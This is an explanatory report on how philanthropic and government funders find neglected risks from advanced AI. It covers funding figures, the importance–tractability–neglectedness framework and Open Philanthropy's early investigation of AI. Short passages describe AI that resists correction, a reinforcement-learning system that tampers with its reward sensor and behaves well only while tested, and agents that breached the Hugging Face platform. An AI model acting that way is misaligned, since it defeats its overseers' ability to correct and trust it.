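# Finding neglected risks from advanced AI: how funders look for gaps and how well their methods work

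## What is a neglected risk from advanced AI, and who decides what gets funded?

A neglected risk from advanced AI is a serious harm that highly capable AI systems could cause, and that people spend little money or effort on preventing relative to its size. Foundations, individual donors, government institutes and AI companies all pay for work to reduce risks from AI. None can fund everything, so each has to judge where extra money would do the most good. Some rely on instinct or choose from whoever applies, while others use explicit methods, such as scoring problems against each other, surveying experts or writing scenarios.

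The risks themselves fall into a handful of kinds, which overlap:

- **Misalignment:** an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and people may be unable to correct or stop it.
- **Misuse:** a person, group or state uses AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into computer networks.
- **Concentration of power:** a small group uses its control of advanced AI to gain lasting power over everyone else.
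- **Gradual loss of human influence:** companies, governments and households hand decisions to AI one after another, until people no longer steer the institutions they depend on.
- **Harm to AI systems or animals:** people could mistreat AI systems in great numbers if some of those systems turn out to be able to suffer, and AI could make practices that hurt animals cheaper and more widespread.

The worst versions of several of these are existential risks, meaning that they threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

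Philanthropists have funded work on misalignment for longer than work on any other risk from advanced AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace this history to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. In 2005 the institute turned to the dangers of such a system. Together with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, it treated alignment as an extremely hard technical problem, and much of the field still uses its vocabulary. A separate community, usually called AI ethics, studies discrimination, transparency, inequality and power. A funder who counts only AI safety organisations will therefore probably find concentration of power more neglected than one who also counts AI ethics scholarship.

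### What "neglected" can mean

In the plainest sense, a risk is neglected if little money goes to it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) makes a typical argument of this kind, that philanthropists spent about $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, roughly 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. Money is also the easiest thing to count, so it is a convenient input for the ITN framework, a way to compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

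A problem can have money and still lack people able to work on it. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held back the funder's early AI work. The shortage of people persists, partly because AI companies compete for the same staff and can pay them millions of dollars a year. More money helps little unless it funds training or salaries that can draw people away from those companies.

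A risk can also be neglected when money and staff both exist but nobody is doing the work that would change the outcome. Berger's example is that a good theoretical paper on how to use AI labour for safety research is still a long way from a plan that a funder could act on. He adds that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or in effect built the organisation. Reviewing applications would not have revealed those gaps, because nobody had applied. Coefficient now advertises for founders through *Project Tailwind*, a call for new organisations to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

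The source of the money can matter as well as the amount. Coefficient Giving points out that, in policy work, a conservative group benefits from having recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones. Such a group may have more influence with a small sum from one of these donors than with a large sum from someone else.

### Who allocates the money

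Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, distributes more money for AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The couple still supply most of its funds. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare.

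Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find how their money or careers can do the most good. Many of them count catastrophic risks from AI among the most important problems, alongside global poverty and the treatment of animals.

Both the funders and part of the industry share its ideas. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. They moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is that publication's main funder). Campos and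 Schiff repeat other scholars' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". If the criticism is fair, funders who see the danger the same way will tend to overlook the same risks. Coefficient has asked for more independent donors, saying they could correct its blind spots.

Smaller funders and advisers exist, and some are growing quickly. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, has these estimates for grants on AI safety alone, in a version from August 2026:

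| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Largest funder; mainly Tuna and Moskovitz's money |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Swiss non-profit; misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
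| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | New fund with several backers, Tallinn and Moskovitz among them |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation; academic research |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Open platform where independent regrantors choose |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 |

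Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money appears twice because one fund passes it through another. Longview's figure for 2026, for example, is just double the growth in its published running total, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Taken at face value, the rows imply that Coefficient's share will fall from about three quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, so it would still decide most of what gets funded.

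Governments also allocate money. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models, set up the Alignment Project to fund outside researchers. A $7.5 million contribution from OpenAI helped bring the fund to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The institute selects the projects, and OpenAI says its contribution has no influence on the process.

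None of the totals above include the safety research that AI companies pay their own staff to do. These companies also increasingly fund outside work. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to the cyberdefence of essential services (*OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, The Straits Times, 2026). That package includes AI tools, training and technical help, so it is not comparable with $1 billion in cash grants.

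The OpenAI Foundation is legally a charity, and the largest in the United States by assets. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave only about $41 million in grants in 2025. Nearly all of that went to community organisations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), which explains the zero in the table. By December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing. Only part of those commitments concerns AI risk, because they cover every cause the foundation supports, including disease research.

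Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic listed on the stock market in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, assuming OpenAI also lists. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, depends on Coefficient's grants. Stan argues that if philanthropy comes to depend on AI fortunes, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' valuations.

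### How fast the baseline has moved

A risk is neglected only relative to some level of spending, and that level has changed a great deal in two years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from about September 2026, reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

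These totals cover technical AI safety, security and field-building, which means training people and setting up organisations. Biosecurity is counted separately, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time of the announcement. Coefficient does not state whether the totals include grants for AI policy. The totals are also commitments, and several of the large grants run for more than a year. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three. Grantees may therefore have much less to spend in 2026 than the headline figure.

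The total for a single funder in a single year depends on which grants are counted. Coefficient's technical AI safety team made $157 million of grants in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. The wider portfolio came to $351 million. The bulletin's estimate of $400 million is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient funds. These figures could all be correct, but using one measure for 2025 and another for 2026 could show growth that didn't happen or hide growth that did.

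The climate comparison is also out of date. The bulletin's rows for 2026 sum to about $1.8 billion, so climate philanthropy at its 2023 level is now five to eight times larger, not 20. The exact ratio isn't very reliable, because Coefficient and the bulletin evidently include different things in their counts of AI safety funding. Dividing Coefficient's climate figure by 20 implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, while the bulletin's rows for 2025 add up to roughly $540 million, even though Coefficient's own giving doubled between those years.

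Funders themselves did not confidently predict the rise. In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff would be busy creating new organisations. Six months later it was on track for nearly three times the 2025 total. Growth in total spending on AI safety is also weak evidence about funding for any one risk, since concentration of power or the welfare of AI systems can receive almost none of the increase.

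### Why the choice is hard

A funder of malaria programmes can learn from whether deaths fall. Coefficient credits its global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives. Its list of AI safety successes consists of intermediate results: tests that government institutes have adopted, research groups that have grown, and courses that thousands of people have taken. It is much harder to establish whether any of these has made a catastrophe less likely. Campos and Schiff explain that some of the harms are in the future and can't be studied yet, so funders get little feedback on which strategies work.

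Experts also disagree about how likely these risks are. Some founders of the field expected AI capabilities to accelerate sharply at some point, while critics regard the most severe scenarios as speculative. Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the right model of the world, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. Decisions about funding work on AI risk meet all three conditions. The disagreement about value is sharpest over the welfare of AI systems themselves, since a funder who doubts that software can suffer will not see a neglected risk there.

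The field also changes while funders study it. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was still catching up in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a much smaller fund that tries to fill urgent gaps quickly, was already funding some of that work. Forecasts can go out of date quickly too. In one survey, domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would increase fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Frontier models reached some of those capabilities within months of the survey.

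## How is neglectedness scored, and when does the score mislead?

The ITN framework assesses a problem by its importance (how much good solving it would do), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness. The fullest public account is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. 80,000 Hours credits Coefficient Giving with the original framework and worked out a numerical version with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute.

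When Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) why Coefficient would make AI a major priority, he discussed the framework's criteria in words and scored none of them. He estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His case for neglectedness relied more on who was working on the risks than on total spending. AI research was a large field, but few organisations worked mainly on its risks, and their staff overlapped little with mainstream machine learning researchers. Tractability had long been his biggest doubt, since research on a technology decades away might be useless by the time it arrived, but conversations about open technical problems changed his mind. He gave job losses from automation lower priority than misuse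 and accidents, partly because he thought that problem was somewhat less neglected.

### The formula

The numerical version defines each factor as a ratio (80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability"):

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

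The share of the problem solved appears in one denominator and one numerator, so it cancels, as does the proportional increase in resources. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value a funder wants to know.

In this formula, neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources from one more dollar. A grant of $1 million adds 10% to a budget of $10 million but only 0.1% to a budget of $1 billion. Tractability is usually easiest to think of as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. 80,000 Hours adopted that definition in 2017. Before then, it scored tractability by qualitative judgement.

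One complaint is that the formula is circular, since anyone who knows all three ratios already knows the good done per dollar and has no need to split it up. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that the product equals expected value under idealised definitions, but notes that the factors then stop being a heuristic and that people probably don't apply them this way. The practical defence is that the parts are often easier to guess than the whole. Few people could say what $1,000 achieves in AI safety, but many could estimate the field's budget and roughly guess what doubling it would do.

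Budgets and stakes differ enormously between problems, so 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a factor of ten. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the factors. Here are two invented problems, scored with its tables:

| | Problem A | Score | Problem B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in extinction risk if solved | 1% | 14 | 0.1% | 12 |
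| Share solved by doubling the effort | 1% | 4 | 1% | 4 |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | 4 | $10 million | 8 |
| Total | | 22 | | 24 |

Problem B scores two points higher, so a dollar should do ten times as much good there, even though solving A would be ten times better. A direct calculation gives the same result. Doubling A's budget costs $1 billion and lowers the risk by 0.01 of a percentage point, while doubling B's costs $10 million and lowers it by 0.001 of a point. But 80,000 Hours considers a gap of three points or less a close call, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100. By that standard, B's estimated tenfold advantage isn't enough to choose it over A.

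### Why a bigger budget lowers the value of the next dollar

The formula holds for any relationship between money and progress, but a funder has to assume a particular one to infer marginal value from a budget. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem.

The derivation is short. Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the resources already going to it, and s(R) the share solved with those resources. The value of one more dollar is V × s′(R), where s′(R) is the extra share that the dollar solves. Multiplying and dividing by R gives the three factors:

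V × [R × s′(R)] × (1/R)

Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, and s(R) the share of it solved when R dollars are spent. If returns are logarithmic, s(R) equals k × ln(R) plus a constant, so s′(R) equals k/R and the next dollar is worth V × k/R. Here V is importance, the fixed number k is tractability, and 1/R is neglectedness. Doubling the budget therefore halves the value of the next dollar.

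For example, Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending rose from $168 million in 2024 to about $1 billion in 2026. If that spending were the whole field's budget, and nothing else changed, the next dollar in 2026 would achieve 168/1,000, or about one sixth, of what it would have achieved in 2024. The additional $832 million would still achieve about 36% of what it would have if every dollar had been as valuable as the first. In the 80,000 Hours scoring, a sixfold rise in spending lowers a problem's score by about 1.5 points, a gap small enough to count as a close call. Growth on this scale is a reason for a funder to review its ranking, but it can't settle the ranking by itself.

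The condition that nothing else changed is also a strong one. If better AI models have made safety research six times as productive since 2024, the next dollar is worth as much now as it was then.

In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that logarithmic returns are a good first approximation for any area that contains many dissimilar problems, such as a research field or a set of policy campaigns. His companion essay explains why. Suppose the difficulty of the problems ranges over several orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude contains a similar number of problems, and hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If people start with the easiest problems, each new order of magnitude will take about ten times as much money as the last and yield roughly the same benefit.

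Some data fit the logarithmic law. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown linearly, while the resources spent on finding them grew exponentially. Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law in 1978 from counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. But the argument fails at the start and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with its total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. Under a square-root law, after the same rise from $168 million to $1 billion, the next dollar would achieve about two fifths as much as before, instead of one sixth. Research on AI risk is young enough for this difference to matter, although Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors measures progress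 well.

Logarithmic returns can apply even to a single problem where a partial solution is worthless. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a funder who knows only that the total effort needed lies between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, and who considers each order of magnitude in between equally likely. Raising total effort from z₀ to z₁ within that range then increases the chance of success by log(z₁/z₀) ÷ log(y/x). For example, if solving alignment would cost between $100 million and $100 billion, going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds about 10 percentage points. The gain is smaller when the range is wider. The essay warns that people often reason from a single best guess instead, conclude that the world will fall just short of solving the problem, and so overestimate the chance that their own contribution will make the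 difference.

### When the least funded area is the worst buy

Some work achieves nothing below a certain size, so the first dollar spent on it can't be the most valuable, as it would be if returns were logarithmic at every level of spending. When Covid-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would hardly have helped, because neither sum could pay for producing and distributing doses to billions of people.

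Suppose a funder is choosing between three equally important areas, A, B and C. In each area, every doubling of useful spending brings one unit of progress. Area A needs a specialised team and secure computers, so it produces nothing until its annual budget reaches $20 million. B and C have no minimum.

| Area | Current budget | Gain from $5M if returns were logarithmic | Real gain from $5M | Real gain from $30M |
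|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2M | 1.81 | 0 | 0.68 |
| B | $10M | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| C | $100M | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

A funder with $5 million who looks only at budgets will pick A and achieve nothing, when even the crowded area C would have been better. With $30 million, A is a better choice than C but still worse than B. The best area therefore depends on the size of the grant and on whether other funders will help reach the minimum.

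Real causes need similar set-up work. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, found several animal welfare problems that apparently nobody was working on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He initially counted this neglect as an advantage, but came to see it as a disadvantage too, because somebody has to do the work of starting a new cause.

80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm. It thinks increasing returns are more common within single organisations than across a whole problem area, where they might occur only if the area is very small. Even then, early work on an untouched problem is useful because it may show that the problem is easier than anyone supposed.

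That reply is more convincing for a large funder than a small one, because a donor with $100,000 can't cover a $2 million start-up cost that would be minor for Coefficient Giving. But large funders can face obstacles other than money. As noted earlier, Coefficient had to recruit founders before it could make some of its best grants, and a formula that counts only dollars leaves out the months of staff time this takes.

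### Areas that are neglected for a good reason

Funders may be avoiding an area because they have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes study how to prevent its physical causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is extremely hard. If other funders choose well, a large budget could even be evidence that an area is worth funding.

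The formula is supposed to account for hopeless problems by giving them a low tractability score, which offsets their neglectedness. But low tractability is unlikely to offset a very large difference in spending. If doubling the budget solves 1% of a problem, and returns are logarithmic, then solving 10% takes ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the money. Few problems that funders seriously consider are much harder than that. So if two problems are equally important and one receives a thousandth of the money the other does, it is probably still the better one to fund, unless nobody has any idea how to begin on it.

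That last exception matters for AI because some of its risks have no agreed approach. A funder can check by asking why others have stayed away. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether we should expect markets, governments or other people who want to do good to solve the problem, and whether it falls between academic disciplines, where researchers tend to overlook things. Neglect is a good sign when other people don't value what the funder values. Someone who cares about future generations far more than most people should expect to find cheap opportunities to help them. The welfare of AI systems could be a similar case for funders who take it seriously.

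### Counting one fact three times

The everyday meanings of importance, tractability and neglectedness overlap, so a funder can count the same fact three times. For example, a funder scoring the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power might give it a high neglectedness score because few people work on it. The funder might then raise the importance score because the lack of work leaves the danger serious, and the tractability score because nobody has taken the obvious early steps. If the funder adds two points each time, and two points represent a tenfold difference, the area looks a thousand times better instead of ten times better.

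Applying the formula's ratios strictly prevents this. Tractability is then the share of the problem that doubling the budget would solve, whether that budget is $1 million or $1 billion. In a less formal comparison, a funder can ask how important and how tractable each problem would be if all received the same funding.

Strict definitions don't help when the factors are uncertain and linked to each other. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates this with a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000, but a solver has less than a 0.1% chance of finishing it within an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. An hour's work on the box is worth less than $1 on average, because the large reward comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle. Multiplying the average reward ($500.50) by the average chance of success (about a half)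 misses this link and gives about $250.

Alignment could be a bit like this. If it is easy, AI companies may solve it without philanthropic help, so extra work matters little. If it is very hard, extra work matters enormously but will probably fail. Multiplying average importance by average tractability would then overstate the value of a grant. A funder can avoid this by estimating the grant's value separately for an easy, a middling and a hard world, then weighting each estimate by that world's probability. This is more work than a quick scoring exercise, but it can show that most of a grant's value comes from the middle case.

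### Where the boundary falls

Neglectedness also depends on how a funder defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole. That result is reasonable, because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. But the scores mislead when someone compares a carefully chosen narrow problem with a broad one, or redefines a problem to get the ranking they want.

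The worst error is to define a problem one way when scoring its importance and another way when counting its spending. Suppose a field receives $1 billion a year, and one of its subproblems receives $10 million and accounts for 1% of the value at stake. The subproblem has a hundredth of the field's importance and a hundredth of its budget, so it should score no better or worse than the field. But a funder who combines the whole field's importance with the subproblem's budget will overstate the subproblem's value a hundredfold. This adds four points on the 80,000 Hours scale, which makes the subproblem look clearly better than the field when the two are equal.

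A narrow enough definition of a problem can also reduce recorded spending to zero, which makes the formula's result infinite. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. Work done for other reasons also complicates the score. For example, biomedical research that isn't aimed at ageing has probably done more to slow ageing than research that is. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort when it scores neglectedness, then lowers tractability where others are already making progress indirectly. Similarly, a funder of work on AI risk who leaves companies' own safety research out of the spending total must still account for it when judging what a grant would add.

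### Money that has not arrived yet

Annual budgets show only current funding, but much of the work a grant pays for would eventually happen anyway. Cotton-Barratt therefore argues that a funder should value research by how much sooner it brings progress, which requires a forecast of future funding. In his example, if the medical research budget grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3% of growth adds about 0.6 months. A funder can then model later budgets to estimate how much of the gain from extra spending today would have happened anyway.

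The correction is large for AI safety. Suppose that in 2024 a funder paid for research that would stay useful for years, and estimated its value using that year's spending of $168 million. By the end of 2026, Coefficient alone will have committed about $1.5 billion over three years. If all that money buys the same kind of research, and the results matter only at the end of the period, then under the formula a dollar spent in 2024 is worth about a ninth of the original estimate.

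This probably overcorrects. Early grants train people whom later grants employ, and can attract other donors. Their results may also be needed before the later money arrives. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for future spending, and advises people to avoid extreme scores and consider where resources are heading. Forecasts are also unreliable, as Coefficient's caution about its own giving in 2026 showed. A funder can at least check whether its ranking would change if a problem's budget grew tenfold in three years. Problems that would stay near the top are better candidates for long grants than those that rank high only if their budgets stay small.

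### When to estimate the effect directly

Michael Dickens, a writer on effective altruism, argued in *Evaluation frameworks* (2016) that people overuse the ITN framework because they forget that it compares problems, while donors pay for solutions. A donor who chooses a neglected problem over a crowded one may find only weak projects there and miss an excellent project that nobody has funded. Dickens would use the framework for a rough overview, then estimate how much good each specific project would do with extra money. His own method is to start with what a project has achieved so far, judge how strong the evidence for that is, and then look for reasons why new funding might achieve more or less.

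Estimating the cost-effectiveness of grants directly can reverse a ranking based on neglectedness. Suppose a $4 million grant has a 5% chance of getting all the leading AI companies to adopt a certain safety test, and a $10 million grant has a 20% chance. The expected cost per adoption is $80 million for the smaller grant and $50 million for the larger. The larger grant is the better buy even if its field is much more crowded, and the calculation doesn't use either field's budget.

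The 5% and the 20% are hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours designed its framework for areas such as political advocacy and original research, where circumstances keep changing and nobody has good data on past projects. Much work on AI risk is like this, and a precise-looking estimate built on guesses can mislead as badly as a score. The case for switching from scores to direct estimates is strongest when a funder has a specific proposal with a budget and can say what would happen without the grant. It is also strong when the work has a known minimum size, when only a complete solution counts, or when the scores are within about three points of each other. Without a proposal, a funder has little to estimate, and the score is mainly useful for deciding which areas deserve a closer look.

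## How do funders investigate an area before committing money?

Large funders usually investigate in stages, because scoring an area takes hours but studying it properly takes months. They draw up a long list of candidate areas and give each one a shallow investigation, which is a short, time-limited study that helps them decide whether to look further. Areas that still look promising get a deeper study and then a few initial grants. If those go well, the funder sets up a standing programme with its own staff and budget.

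Suppose a funder has 20 candidate areas, and a shallow investigation of each takes one month of staff time while a deeper study takes six. Studying all 20 in depth would take 120 months. Investigating all 20 briefly and then studying the most promising four in depth would take 44, a reduction of almost two thirds. In exchange, the funder would accept some chance, say 20%, of rejecting the best area after the shallow investigation. It would probably never learn of the mistake, because funders stop studying areas they reject.

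### Open Philanthropy's first look at AI

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, left an unusually full public record of these stages for AI. Karnofsky's team published its shallow investigation on GiveWell's website in August 2015. In a shallow investigation, staff typically work for a fixed time and then stop, even if questions remain. The team was already looking into global catastrophic risks, and AI seemed worth investigating because the potential stakes were high and few philanthropists appeared to be paying attention.

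In this case the brief study came after years of informal contact. GiveWell staff had been talking to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2011, partly because GiveWell's audience was interested in it. In 2014 they published notes from conversations with three senior computer scientists. They then paused the investigation when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with existential risks, was about to hold a conference on the subject, and they attended it. So AI was on the list because people close to GiveWell already cared about it. It is unclear from this history whether a systematic search would also have found it.

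Karnofsky's team asked what the problem was, what a philanthropist could do about it, and who else was working on it. It found few organisations in the field. It reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised about $1.2 million in 2014, and that the Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million, which also paid for work on other existential risks. Three more organisations were too new to have budget figures. Elon Musk had donated the largest sum, $10 million, which the Future of Life Institute was to pass on to researchers.

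The investigation also found a gap within the field, which had done less analysis of how governments or other groups might use advanced AI as a weapon or for social control. Both of the established institutes concentrated on the risk of losing control of such a system. Dario Amodei, then a Baidu researcher and an adviser to the team, and later a co-founder of Anthropic, was particularly worried about AI that could run a country's military strategy. He feared that nuclear deterrence might become unstable if one state expected another to gain such a system. He thought this could be one of the most serious and least studied risks, though also one of the hardest to address. The team considered misuse potentially as important as loss of control. It also named unemployment and the legal and moral standing of AI systems as concerns, but did not examine either closely.

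The evidence that anyone could make progress was much thinner. The team relied on three observations:

- Very few researchers worked on these risks, and hardly any of them were experts in machine learning.
- Many machine learning researchers had signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI robust and beneficial, and hundreds had applied for Musk's money.
- The team and its two main advisers, Amodei and the doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt, found it intuitively plausible that success on the proposed research topics would reduce the risk.

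The first observation is about neglectedness, and the second shows that researchers were willing to do the work. Only the third directly addresses whether the work would help, and it was a small group's intuition. That may be the best evidence a shallow investigation can find on such a question, and it was enough to justify a closer look.

The team also sought out people who thought the risks weren't worth preparing for. It found their arguments largely unconvincing, partly because many critics attacked the idea of a conscious, hostile machine and ignored the case of a system that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective. A more serious objection was that if the largest risks were decades away, other people would do the most important work once the dangers were easier to understand, and early grants would be redundant. The team replied that a research field takes years to build, and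 that some risks might arrive sooner than expected.

### The deeper study and the decision of 2016

The shallow investigation ended with six questions for further study. By May 2016, when Karnofsky announced that AI would become a major priority, Open Philanthropy had made uneven progress on them:

| Question in August 2015 | Position in May 2016 |
|---|---|
| How soon might advanced AI arrive, and what risks would it bring? | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or at least 1% on a more cautious reading of the evidence |
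| Which technical research matters most, and who should do it? | A list of promising problems, which advisers were still helping to rank |
| What could policy work do about misuse? | Initial conversations only |
| Should a philanthropist pay for doctorates and fellowships? | Yes, as one of the planned types of grant |
| Could funding models from fields such as nuclear security be adapted? | Staff were looking for past cases in which philanthropists had helped a technical field to grow |
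| Is misuse a bigger risk than loss of control? | Unresolved; experts disagreed widely about the danger of accidents |

Karnofsky now rated the area extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. His view of its tractability had changed most. He had worried that early technical work would be obsolete before it mattered, but this concern applied much less if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the scenario he most wanted to prepare for. One of the open problems that helped to change his mind concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A sufficiently capable system might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and might behave well in every test until it could.

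His argument for growing the field did not depend on any of these problems mattering. If grants increased the number of skilled people who understood the risks, those people could work on whatever proved important later. This approach is reasonable under uncertainty, but it makes a programme hard to assess because almost any grant that trains someone counts as a partial success.

To test its views outside its own circle, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it didn't already know well, and had spoken to 25 by the time of the announcement. About three quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Staff tried especially hard to reach sceptics but met fewer than they had expected, which made them slightly more positive about the plan. However, most of the researchers had spent little time thinking about the risks, and a few prominent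 people who staff thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Without these likely critics, the sample would look more favourable than the profession as a whole, so the interviews could support little more than a slight change of view.

The decision also went against one of Open Philanthropy's defaults. At the time, the organisation was shorter of staff than of money, so it preferred areas with plenty of "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate and recommend quickly. AI had few such grants, but Karnofsky decided to commit senior staff time and review the result after about a year. The default would work badly as a general filter for neglected risks, because an area that few people have worked on will have few organisations ready to receive grants.

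Karnofsky listed his doubts about the cause. His forecast of when transformative AI would arrive was debatable, and he couldn't share all the reasons for it. Catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent. Well-funded AI companies had expressed interest in reducing the risks and might do all the useful work themselves. Publicity about the risks could lead to exaggerated media coverage and premature regulation. He also worried about an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced each other's belief that the cause was important. Writing down such doubts before the grants begin lets anyone check later which of them came true.

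### From first grants to a standing programme

Karnofsky planned to fund existing organisations, as well as academic centres, workshops or individual researchers working on the most important technical problems. He also wanted independent analysis of policy questions, and fellowships for people who could combine technical knowledge with an understanding of the risks. Because he was unsure when transformative AI would come and what form it would take, he preferred work likely to be useful in many scenarios.

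The programme needed outside experts because non-technical staff can't judge technical proposals well. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's grants, and an expert panel chose the recipients. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own non-technical staff had been choosing them. Experts are good at spotting weak proposals, but they tend to know the problems their own field already recognises, so a panel of machine learning researchers may be less help in finding a mainly political risk.

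A standing programme makes investigation easier because its staff know the people in the field, can compare a new proposal with earlier ones and don't have to argue each year that the whole area deserves money. But the programme also keeps the priorities of the first study. Karnofsky had given job losses lower priority partly because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond, though he noted that this could easily change. If it does, the staff of a programme on accidents and misuse may not notice, because they have little reason to revisit areas that the first study set aside. A funder can reduce this problem by scheduling new shallow investigations of neighbouring areas, even while its existing programme is doing well.

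### Founders Pledge's guide for donors

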